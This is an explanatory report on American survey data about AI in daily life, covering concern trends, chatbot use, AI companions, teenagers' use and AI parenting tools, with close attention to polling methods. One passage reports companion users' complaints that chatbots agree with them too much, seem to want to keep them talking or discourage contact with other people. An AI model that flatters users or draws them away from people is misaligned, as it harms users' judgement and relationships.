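# Public attitudes toward AI in everyday life, and why some users reject AI substitutes for human interaction

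## How do Americans feel about AI in daily life?

The form of artificial intelligence (AI) Americans know best is the chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT or Gemini that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. About half of American adults now use one. Companies also sell more specialised products for private life. These include AI companions, which people use for friendship, emotional support or romance, and parenting assistants, which use AI to help parents plan, give them advice or reminders, or make content for their children. While these products have spread, the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life has risen from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026.

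The same AI program can help a person or take that person's place. If a father asks a chatbot to suggest a picture book about going to the dentist, then reads the book to his daughter at bedtime, the chatbot is assisting him. If he instead leaves a talking device in her bedroom to tell the story and answer her questions, the device is substituting for him. Many cases lie in between, such as a chatbot that drafts his birthday message to his sister. Pollsters seldom use the words "assistance" and "substitution", but the distinction makes their results easier to interpret, because people who welcome AI for one kind of use often refuse it for the other.

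### How pollsters measure attitudes

Most figures on this subject come from surveys of 1,000 to 5,000 people. How the pollster found those people usually matters more than how many there were.

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, runs a probability panel, meaning one recruited by random sampling. According to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew draws addresses at random from a Postal Service file that covers between 90% and 98% of the population, mails a letter to each, and picks the adult in the household with the next birthday. Nobody can volunteer, unlike in an opt-in panel, where anyone may sign up and the pollster afterwards matches or weights the volunteers to resemble the population in characteristics such as age, education and past vote.

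Volunteers can match the country on all of those traits and still give unusual answers. For this reason, Roser (2026) leaves opt-in polls out of his comparison of AI surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% agreed. A similar but smaller gap appears in surveys about AI. In the opt-in survey behind YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 14% said they had used AI for companionable conversation, compared with 5% in a telephone poll of randomly generated numbers by Quinnipiac University (2026). The two pollsters worded the item differently, so sampling may not explain the whole gap.

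Random recruitment has its own weakness because most people ignore the letter. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 12% of those it had approached over the years answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 87% of the panelists whom Pew then sampled responded. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of about 3%. Pew tries to correct for this by weighting on many traits, including how often people use the internet. Internet use matters here because people who dislike computers might well skip a survey that is mostly online. It is hard to know whether the weights remove all of that bias.

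The margin of error covers none of this. It measures only the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, at the usual 95% level of confidence, the margin is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *p* is the share of people who give a certain answer. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, so pollsters quote it for that value. Pew's survey of June 2026 had 3,488 respondents. Dividing 0.25 by 3,488 and taking the square root gives 0.00847; multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0166, or about 1.7 percentage points. Yet Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) puts the margin at 1.8.

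The difference comes from weighting. If a sample has too few young men without degrees, the pollster counts each one more heavily, which also magnifies any chance oddity in his answers. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision by the design effect, which is the squared margin with weighting divided by the squared margin without it. Pew's is roughly 1.2, so its 3,488 respondents give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 3,000. Other polls lose more precision. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania probability survey of 1,320 adults, has a design effect of 1.67, which raises its margin from 2.7 points to 3.48. YouGov reports a margin of ±3.9 points for 1,082 people, and its most heavily weighted respondent counted more than a hundred times as much as its least. YouGov's margin is also less certain because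 the formula assumes random selection, and its panelists selected themselves.

ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) note in their October poll that differences between polls can come from question wording as well as sampling error. Whatever the sampling method, the same person can also be gloomy when asked about attitudes toward AI and cheerful when asked about using it, because the first answer is a judgement, often about the whole country in some distant year, while the second is a report of what that person does.

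### Concern since 2021

In its longest series on the subject, Pew Research Center asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the results by age.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
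|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the rise in the national figure happened between December 2022 and August 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT came out. Pew reworded the question after 2021, but the 2022 result was almost the same as the 2021 result, so the rewording cannot explain the jump. The figure has barely moved since 2023. The two-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is smaller than the two surveys' combined margin of error, about 2.4 points, and could be chance.

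Although overall concern has held steady, age groups have moved in opposite directions. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, the first time a majority of them has given this answer, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Margins of error for single age groups are wide, probably around five points for the youngest, but changes of 12 and 13 points are too large to be chance. Excitement among adults under 30 also fell, from 25% in 2021 to 11%. Jobs may be part of the reason. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to leave the United States with fewer jobs over the next two decades rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But that share also rose by eight points among people in their thirties and forties, whose concern about AI in daily life grew only a little over the same two years, so fear for jobs is unlikely to be the only cause.

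Other pollsters who recruit at random get similar results. Roser compared Pew's result with four more surveys from 2026, by Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in every one. The margin varied widely. Pew had more than five concerned adults for each excited one, whereas in Quinnipiac's survey 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good. Much of that difference comes from whether the pollster offers a middle answer, which many people choose when they can. Results are closer on the pace of the technology. In February 2026, 63% told Pew that AI is advancing too quickly, and 64% told the Associated Press and its polling partner NORC much the same in the autumn, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

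People who say they are "more concerned than excited" about AI do not necessarily dislike every use of it. Annenberg asked about AI's expected impact in thirteen areas, seven in early spring and six in summer. Medical research and discoveries was the only area where more people expected a positive impact over ten years (57%) than a negative one (16%). For mental health and well-being, 17% expected a positive impact and 48% a negative one; for children's safety online, 11% and 61%; and for personal privacy, 6% and 69%.

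Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report in Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that 57% of adults rated the risks of AI for society as high, while 25% rated the benefits as high. Pew let people explain their ratings in their own words. Among those who saw high risks, the most common reason, given by 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. One woman in her thirties wrote that running into obstacles and overcoming them is "essential to forming our character." Fewer people named false information (18%), loss of control over AI (17%) or misuse such as crime (11%). Those who saw high benefits mostly mentioned saved time. So a fair number of critics worry about what AI does to people even when it works well.

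### Use without much enthusiasm

In the February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by Gottfried and colleagues, 49% said they use chatbots, compared with 33% who said in the summer of 2024 that they had ever used one. About a quarter of adults now use chatbots every day. People mostly use them for practical tasks, with 42% of all adults using them to look up information and 38% of employed adults using them for work, while 10% use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

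Over the next twenty years, 16% of the same people expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 40% a negative one, and 31% an equal mixture, while 13% were not sure. Young adults combine heavy use with pessimism more than any other age group. Among those under 30, two-thirds use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society, compared with 23% and 35% of people aged 65 and over. Men and women are now about equally likely to use a chatbot, but 22% of men and only 11% of women expect AI to be good for society.

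Some Americans use AI while disapproving of its effects, and there are a few likely reasons. When people hear "AI," 29% think first of a chatbot, but 8% think of robots and science fiction, so a question about AI and society may bring to mind something quite unlike the tool on their phone. People may also judge AI's effect on themselves separately from its effect on society. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% of adults in the October poll called AI bad for society, but they split evenly on its effect on them personally, with 50% calling it good and 49% bad. Some exposure to AI is also largely involuntary. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and in Pew's 2025 survey 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives.

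Americans who use AI more tend to view it more favorably. Annenberg grouped its respondents by how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Among those who had not, 9% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country and 54% a negative one. Among light users, the figures were 14% and 40%, while heavy users split evenly at 29% each. Using AI may make people more accepting of it, or people who already like AI may use it more. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Expectations about privacy barely differed by use, with 68% or 69% of each group expecting AI to make it worse.

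Half of adults do not use chatbots, mostly for reasons other than not knowing how. Pew asked these non-users how much each of five possible reasons applied to them.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason |
|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% |
| Concern about how personal information will be used | 54% |
| Lack of trust that the information is accurate | 45% |
| Not knowing how to use them | 29% |
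| Fear that others will judge them | 3% |

Forty percent of non-users said they were not at all likely to try a chatbot within a year, and another 27% said they were not too likely. Lack of interest is hard to interpret. It could mean that a person has no use for a chatbot, such as a retiree with no reports to write or code to debug. Other respondents may object to chatbots but have chosen "not interested" as the closest answer, because Pew's list had no option for people who think using chatbots is wrong or who would rather ask a human being.

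### Which roles people accept for AI

Product makers most need to know where people would accept AI, which general questions about concern don't measure. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked 5,023 adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas.

| Area | Big or small role | No role at all |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% | 12% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70% | 13% |
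| Searching for fraud in benefit claims | 70% | 15% |
| Developing new medicines | 66% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% | 22% |
| Providing mental health support | 46% | 36% |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 33% | 47% |
| Making decisions about how to govern | 27% | 60% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 19% | 66% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 11% | 73% |

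Americans accept AI for jobs such as weather forecasting, which involve sifting large amounts of data and rarely depend on a personal relationship. They reject it for jobs that would give it authority over citizens, such as serving on juries or governing, and more firmly for personal matters such as love and faith. The danger of a mistake does not explain this pattern very well. 61% would let AI help identify criminal suspects, where a false match can ruin somebody's life, while 66% want it kept out of judging whether two people could fall in love, where a bad guess wastes an evening.

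Education makes a large difference to which roles Americans accept for AI. For weather forecasts, 88% of people with a postgraduate degree see a place for AI, compared with 62% of those with no more than a high school diploma. But majorities at every level of education reject AI in matchmaking. This suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main obstacle, since the best educated have heard the most about AI and would otherwise be expected to be much more comfortable with this use too. Pew's respondents were generally open to some help, with 73% saying they would let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day tasks, though only 13% would let it assist a lot.

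These findings date from June 2025, which is old for a technology that changes so quickly, and later surveys revise some of them. In April 2026 YouGov asked people about tasks from a list of 23, and whether they had used AI for each, would consider it, or would not. The most refused task was conversation for companionship, which 69% would not consider; only 3% were unsure, fewer than for any other task. The least refused was looking up the answer to a question, at 20%. Coding was refused by 52%, presumably in large part because most people never write code. But 52% also ruled out having AI write an email to someone, which nearly everybody has to do, and 50% ruled out asking it for advice on a personal matter. Both tasks are close to the line between helping with human interaction and replacing it. YouGov gave each person a random 15 of the 23 tasks, so only about 700 people answered about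 any one task, and they came from an opt-in panel. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

A competing explanation is that people mind the consequences for themselves more than the loss of human contact. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, based on a survey of 2,500 adults in March 2026, describes Americans as comfortable with AI for impersonal or boring tasks such as proofreading, and uncomfortable with it for medical diagnoses, taxes, personal finances and driving a taxi. Tasks like filing taxes involve little human connection, so a theory of why people refuse AI has to account for the stakes as well as relationships.

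Medicine is useful for comparing the two motives because a doctor's work includes paperwork, technical judgement and a relationship with the patient. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) draws on Pew's June 2026 survey. It found that 78% of respondents would accept AI for translation, including 52% who would accept it only if a person does a final review and 26% who would accept AI working alone. Resistance grows with the stakes. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% want AI to have no role and 5% would let it decide unsupervised. For their own diagnosis and treatment, 60% are uncomfortable with AI and 30% are comfortable.

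However, the public is evenly divided on how AI will affect patients' health, with 37% expecting it to lead to better health and 36% to worse. People are more pessimistic about the relationship between patients and doctors. In the web edition of the report (Pasquini, 2026), 47% say AI will make that relationship worse, and 10% say it will make it better. At least 27% of adults therefore expect AI to improve patients' health without expecting it to improve their relationship with doctors.

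Americans also worry about AI's effect on relationships outside the doctor's office. In 2025, half of Pew's respondents said AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5% said it will make them better. Among adults under 30, 58% said worse, compared with about 40% of those 65 and over. Chatbot users report much less harm in their own lives. When Gottfried and colleagues asked them in 2026 how chatbots affect their relationships with other people, 72% said they neither help nor hurt, 13% said they help and 15% said they hurt. Most of these users use chatbots for information and work, which would not affect their friendships even if using a chatbot as a friend might. People may also notice the harm more readily in others, or it may develop too slowly for anyone to report after a year or two.

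## What do Americans think of AI companions, and who uses them?

Estimates of how many Americans use AI companions range from 4% to 35%, even though the polls all took place between February and May 2026. The estimates differ mainly because the pollsters counted different things. Some people use companionship apps such as Character.AI or Replika, where they talk with an invented character. Many more use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and there is no settled term for having personal conversations with these.

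### Counting the users

Gottfried and colleagues at Pew report the lowest figures, with 10% of adults using chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. People were counted only if they agreed that one of those descriptions fit their own use, and someone who chats with Gemini most evenings might not call it companionship. Only 3% use Character.AI, the one companion app on Pew's list of seven chatbots.

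*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts the figure much higher, at 27% of adults who use the internet. In May, YouGov screened about 4,000 members of its opt-in panel to find and interview 1,000 companion users. To qualify, a person had to use chatbots at least occasionally and to have used AI in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was amusement or entertainment, so someone who normally uses ChatGPT only for work but asked it once during that period for a funny poem would count as a companion user.

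The survey's full tables (Rainie and Husser, 2026) give the share of the 1,000 users who chose each purpose. Multiplying each share by 27% gives a rough estimate of how common that purpose is among all online adults.

| Purpose in the past six months | Share of companion users | Approximate share of online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement or entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
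| Discussing feelings or things on their minds | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Roleplaying situations they might face | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

Broken down by purpose, Elon's results are close to Pew's. About 10% of online adults ask AI for personal advice and 5% turn to it when lonely, compared with Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Under Elon's definition, at least a quarter of Pew's respondents would count as companion users, because that many use chatbots for fun or entertainment.

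Excluding amusement would lower the 27% by the share of people who chose nothing else. Among the least frequent users, who open a chatbot only a few times a year, the shares choosing the other six purposes add up to 56%, so at least 44% qualified through amusement alone. This group is only about 80 people, and daily users chose the emotional purposes far more often. Still, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) overstated its result when it announced that 27% of online adults have "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI.

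The highest figure comes from Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026). Verasight, a polling company, asked 1,000 adults on a single day in May, "Have you ever used AI companion apps?" Thirty-five percent said they had, including 10% who had used one once, 17% who had done so several times, and 8% who called themselves frequent users. Verasight recruits some of its panel at random, by post and text message, and others through targeted online outreach.

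The question didn't define a companion app, and many respondents probably counted ChatGPT or their phone's assistant. Another result from the same survey supports this. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 40% of a half-sample said they had never interacted with an AI chatbot. If that figure and the companion-app figure are both right, well over half of people who have ever used a chatbot have also tried a companion app. That is hard to believe when Pew finds 3% using Character.AI, unless the other apps combined are many times more popular. The 8% who use companion apps frequently are closer to what other pollsters find, as are the 6% in Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025) who said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot.

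The best estimate is that about one adult in ten takes personal troubles to a chatbot and about one in twenty uses one for company. Quinnipiac's telephone poll fits this estimate, with 5% reporting companionable conversation, but the figure in YouGov's April poll was 14%. Elon's survey also drew its respondents from YouGov's panel, and few of them reported seeking company when lonely. Question wording therefore probably explains much of the difference, since people can enjoy a companionable chat without feeling lonely or wanting to say that they are.

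### What the public thinks of them

Most Americans have never used AI for companionship, and many have no firm opinion about its effects. In June 2026, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam asked Pew's random panel whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with three problems (*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 2026).

| Problem | Chatbots mostly help | Chatbots mostly hurt | Unsure | Neither |
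|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Depression | 17% | 36% | 33% | 14% |
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% | 27% | 14% |

No answer has a majority. Critics outnumber supporters by two to one on loneliness and depression, but only by about four to three on stress. This may be because stress often has a practical cause that a chatbot can help with, such as a deadline or an unpaid bill, while a chatbot that keeps a lonely person company takes the place of a friend. However, Kikuchi and colleagues did not ask for reasons, and the 36% who see harm in using chatbots for depression may be thinking more of bad medical advice than of chatbots replacing friends.

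Among Americans who took a side on whether chatbots do more to help or hurt lonely people, those aged 65 and over were more negative than those under 30. About three older people saw harm for each one who saw help, compared with about two to one among the young. The difference was wider still on depression. Young adults were more likely overall to say chatbots do more to hurt lonely people, at 49% compared with 32% of the older group, but only 15% of them were unsure, compared with 40% of the older group.

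Kikuchi and colleagues found modest or no differences by gender, education or income, but larger ones by race and ethnicity. Asian adults were the only group in which more people expected AI companions to help with loneliness (37%) than to make it worse (25%). Among white adults, 16% expected them to help and 43% expected them to make it worse. The figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers.

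These answers all concern how chatbots affect other people. Most chatbot users in Verasight's May poll said that using one had not changed how lonely they themselves felt.

According to Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), 92% of adults are unlikely to consider an AI partner, including 88% who chose "not likely at all." The other 8% said they were at least somewhat likely to. Some of the 92% would presumably turn down a new human partner too, for example because they are happily married. Verasight did not ask about human partners, so its figure does not show how many people object to AI specifically.

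Some people with human partners also seek romance from AI. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* describes a study of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies. Among those dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly interact with chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, the institute's own report, adds that another 20% to 30% have experimented with one, and that regular users typically hide it from their partners. These shares are far higher than Elon's figure of 2% of online adults who use AI for romantic chat. The Wheatley study covers only young people, but age can explain only part of the gap, since 10% of Elon's companion users under 45 reported romantic chat, compared with 9% of companion users of all ages. Differences in wording and sampling probably matter too.

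Americans are less optimistic about AI companions than people in parts of Asia. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 9,912 people in six markets, which the Tokyo media company Star X Gen commissioned. YouGov asked whether "AI intimacy companions" would improve connection and sexual wellness in the next ten years. Half of Indonesians thought so, as did 34% of people in Hong Kong, 24% in Japan, 20% in the United States, 15% in Germany and 9% in Britain.

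Japan is four points from the United States and 26 from Indonesia, which doesn't fit YouGov's description of a split between Asian and Western markets. The category also covers everything from chatbots to sex dolls, and respondents who pictured a doll may have answered quite differently from those who pictured a chatbot. When YouGov asked specifically about dolls, 17% of respondents across the six markets said they would consider using one and 59% said they would not. Among people aged 18 to 24, 48% thought AI companions would make people happier by providing emotional support, compared with about a quarter of those 55 and over.

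### What users talk about and how they describe it

Elon's survey of 1,000 people gives the most detailed picture of American users, though its broad count includes some who used companions only for amusement. Companion users make up 36% of online adults under 30, 38% of those aged 30 to 49, 17% of those aged 50 to 64, and 14% of those 65 and over. Use differs little by education, at 24% among people with no more than a high school diploma, 25% among those with a postgraduate degree, and slightly more among those in between.

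More men than women are companion users, 30% compared with 24%, and much of the difference comes from using AI for entertainment. By the same calculation as before, about 22% of online men and 14% of online women use AI to entertain themselves, while 8% of men and 9% of women use it to discuss their feelings. Men are somewhat more likely to turn to it when lonely, at about 7% compared with 4%. Among the least sociable companion users, 29% have sought company from AI when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable.

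Few of these people have a specially designed companion. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 64% Gemini, but only 8% had used Character.AI, and just 1% used it as their main chatbot. Over half had never customised their chatbot, and 19% had given it a name. Downloads of companion apps are therefore a poor measure of how many Americans confide in AI.

Among personal subjects, users most often explore health and lifestyle with AI (67%), followed by money (41%), career or education (39%), family matters (31%) and legal matters (30%). About a quarter have explored their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. People might otherwise take many of these questions to a doctor, an accountant or a knowledgeable relative. But the Imagining the Digital Future Center also reports that 29% of users have talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships, and 39% have told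 it things they would not tell other people.

Users who explained why they confide in AI often mentioned not being judged. One wrote, in answers collected by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, that it "feels easier to ask questions without feeling judged." Others discuss their sexuality, or things they have done and regret. A few tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. One of these users hides the thoughts from family to avoid worrying them, and from a therapist for fear of forced hospital treatment. Chatbots appeal to such users partly because they can't act on what users tell them, which is also dangerous.

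Most users are satisfied with the advice and support they get. In Elon's survey, 71% say AI gives them good advice, 59% say it gives them the support they need, and 51% say talking to it helps when they are stressed or upset. About three-quarters feel better after a conversation at least sometimes, while 16% feel worse at least sometimes. 39% agree that AI understands them better than most people do.

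The share of respondents who regarded AI as a friend depended on how Elon asked the question. Early in the questionnaire, when respondents chose among three descriptions of their relationship with AI, 45% said it is just a tool, 38% said it is mostly a tool with which they sometimes have friendly conversations, and 17% said it has become somewhat like a friend or confidante. Much later, when asked whether they consider AI a friend, 31% said yes and another 15% said it was more complicated than that. The earlier question offered a middle answer, which may have drawn some people away from the word "friend." The dozens of questions in between, about feelings and trust, may also have changed how respondents saw the relationship.

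Even among AI companion users, 59% would rather talk to friends or family, while 11% would rather talk to AI and 27% value both about equally. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all.

Their most common complaint, made by 35%, is that their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. One user wrote of constantly having to tell it to stop validating personal feelings. Smaller shares say it seems to want to keep them talking (27%), makes them feel less in touch with reality (15%) or discourages them from talking with other people (6%). A majority also expect AI to increase social isolation and loneliness in society, though only 7% say their own chatbot sometimes makes them feel lonely. As in Pew's surveys, people worry about AI's effect on other people's relationships but seldom report harm to their own.

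The written answers show a wider range of views than the percentages do. One respondent called AI "my only real buddy that won't betray me," and another appreciated "an entity with no schedule conflicts." A third chats with AI when bored and has no friends, but wrote, "I imagine if I did I'd rather chat with them." A fourth found that confiding in AI leads to better conversations, much as it does with friends, but did not believe that the AI cared and wrote that seeming to care is "what it is paid to do."

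Other answers in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's collection are hostile. "Humans cannot have relationships with any entity that is not human," wrote one respondent. Another, quoted in the main report, found the idea of AI being anything personal "abhorrent." Both are companion users by Elon's definition and belong to the 27%. Writing an answer was optional and the centre published only a selection, so the collection doesn't show how common each view is. But some respondents clearly object to what AI is, since they use it and find it useful for other things.

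### Teenagers and young adults

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary even more than those for adults. The best-known comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once and over half did so at least a few times a month. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, presented this as evidence that teenagers are replacing human connection with machines. It also backs legislation to ban AI companions for minors.

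The survey, from April and May 2025, defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want." According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), this included ChatGPT and Claude as well as apps such as Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. A teenager who had used ChatGPT for homework could reasonably have answered yes. The sample was also partly opt-in, with 719 teenagers from a probability panel and 341 volunteers, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025).

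About a third of teenagers had used these programs for social interaction or relationships, which included practising conversation, role-playing, friendship, emotional support and romance. The California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* puts the share who used them for emotional support at 12%, as a friend at 9% and for romance at 8%. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on an autumn 2025 survey of the same age group, also reports that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and that 16% had used them for casual conversation. Common Sense's 72% is six times Pew's 12%, but the two surveys largely agree when the same activity is compared.

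In March 2026, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), reaching them through parents on its panel. SSRS asked the children how often they used AI for various purposes, defining AI as a computer program that learns from information and can answer questions, create things and help with tasks. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, ranging from 29% of users aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17.

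These shares are well above Pew's 12%. Some of the increase may be real, given how fast young people have taken up chatbots, but the wording of the questions probably explains more of it. Mentioning a quarrel with a friend counts as discussing a personal problem, but a teenager might not call it getting emotional support. Common Sense also included children who discuss their feelings or problems with AI less than once a month. Only 13% of young AI users do so at least weekly.

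*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a November 2026 study in which Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion must have human friends too.

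The one-third figure is not an estimate for the United States. American, Canadian and British respondents showed the least interest in AI overall, with about 20% using it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Using AI as a companion can mean anything from a few experimental chats to a long attachment. Almost half of the Australians who used AI this way rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles. In most countries the usual rating was medium. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or AI had made them lonelier.

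Common Sense's 2026 survey asked American children whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems, if they could choose. Fifty-six percent chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% an AI chatbot. Among the least happy children, those who rated their lives at 6 or lower out of 10, most would still go to a person first, but 16% would go to a chatbot, compared with 2% of those who gave a 9 or 10.

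## Which AI parenting and childcare tools do parents accept?

Most of the children in Common Sense's survey would take a personal problem to a trusted adult before a chatbot. Companies now sell AI to parents too, for tasks from reading school newsletters to talking with a toddler. Many American parents use AI for planning and practical questions. American parents are about evenly split on whether it is a good idea to ask AI for parenting advice, and most do not want it to be a companion for a young child.

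The products differ in how much of a parent's work they take over.

| Type of tool | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Reads messages and calendars, lists tasks, sends reminders | Fambot, Ollie, Ohai, Familymind |
| Advice | Answers parents' questions about health, sleep or behaviour | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude |
| Monitoring | Watches or tracks a child and alerts the parent | Camera monitors, smart bassinets, parental control apps |
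| Contact with the child | Talks, plays or tells stories | AI toys, story generators, voice assistants |

One program can do several of these jobs. Olivia French, a Texas mother of three who spoke to Good Morning America, uses AI to plan camp lunches and to suggest ways to start conversations about feelings with her older children. The program helps her prepare, but she has the conversations herself.

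### How a logistics app works

About 1,000 families had signed up for Fambot before its public launch, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI wants to become your family's chief of staff*. Fambot's founder, David Reich, gets 20 to 40 emails a day about his children and belongs to about ten WhatsApp groups.

Fambot searches a parent's email for family events. The parent first enters the family's names, ages and school, then connects a Gmail account and a Google calendar, as Fambot's *How it works* explains. The software then picks out emails that concern the family and identifies important senders, such as a child's teacher. If a school newsletter mentions on its ninth page that classes will end at noon on Friday, Fambot extracts the early closing and lists it as an event.

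The parent then sees the event in a daily digest sent by email or text. Fambot also lists what each child needs in a backpack that day, such as a violin. The parent can add the early closing to the calendar with one click and assign the pickup to someone. According to Fambot's *FAQ's*, the app acts when the parent gives it "the green light," so a person still decides who collects the child.

The software could make errors at any of these steps. It might mistake a new coach's email for advertising, put the wrong date on an event, or miss a change announced in a chat group it cannot read. A missing event is harder to catch than a wrong one, because a parent who has stopped reading the newsletters won't notice what the digest left out.

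AI tools that read parents' email miss information that comes home on paper unless somebody photographs it or types it in. The Straits Times' *Can AI apps be a mum's second brain?* (2026) describes a five-year-old in Kansas City whose mother uses one such tool, Ollie. He could not borrow a library book because he had not returned his last one. His family had not realised that the due dates followed a rotating schedule, which he had brought home on paper.

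These apps also need access to a lot of private information. Ohai's *Privacy Policy* covers details about other family members and, if the user allows it, the phone's camera, photos, contacts, calendar and location. The companies told Fast Company Middle East that families choose which data to import, and most said that the AI laboratories supplying their models do not keep it. Customers have little way to check this. Partnership on AI's *Can AI Apps Help Carry the Mental Load for Moms?* advises parents to ask how a company stores their data, who else receives it, and whether the company trains its models on it. But parents can't consent for the other households whose messages fill a school WhatsApp group.

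At least one investor in AI parenting tools objects to using AI to replace conversation with children. In NextView Ventures' *Magical Thinking and Our Investment in Fambot*, a Fambot investor does not want it to become normal for families to "hand off car chats with my kids to AI", but does want help with forgotten soccer gear, to free up attention for asking the children about their day. *DaddyGPT?* (Kral, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested having ChatGPT make a daily podcast for the drive to school.

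### How many parents use AI

Three widely repeated figures suggest that AI is already a normal part of American parenting. The first is from the Bloomberg Opinion column *AI is changing motherhood for the worse*, in which McCloskey (2026) writes that 81% of parents use AI for parenting support. That figure comes from Lurie Children's *AI and Parenting*, an April 2026 survey of 1,004 parents with children under 18, conducted for a Chicago children's hospital. In the survey, 81% said they "have used AI to help with parenting tasks," which could include parents who used it only once. Of that 81%, 43% use it weekly and 15% daily, or about 35% and 12% of all parents surveyed.

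The hospital gives no question wording, recruitment method or margin of error. Its 81% is well above the 49% of all adults who told Pew they use chatbots. This may be partly because parents are younger than the average adult and AI includes more than chatbots, but the sample may also have leaned toward people who are comfortable with technology.

In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, *Parents of children under 18 are more likely to say parents should*, 34% of parents had used AI to help with homework. Lurie's figure is 42%, which would equal 34% of all parents if it refers only to those who use AI. The match suggests that Lurie's results are typical of online surveys, but it does not show that they are accurate for parents as a whole, because YouGov's panel consists of volunteers.

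Lurie's survey also reports that two in three parents say AI has reduced their mental load, the work of remembering, planning and coordinating a household, most of which mothers do. Lurie does not make clear whether this means two-thirds of all parents or only of those who have used AI, which would be about 54% of all parents. Either way, the figure reflects parents' own impressions of relief, which may be accurate but do not measure how much work they still do.

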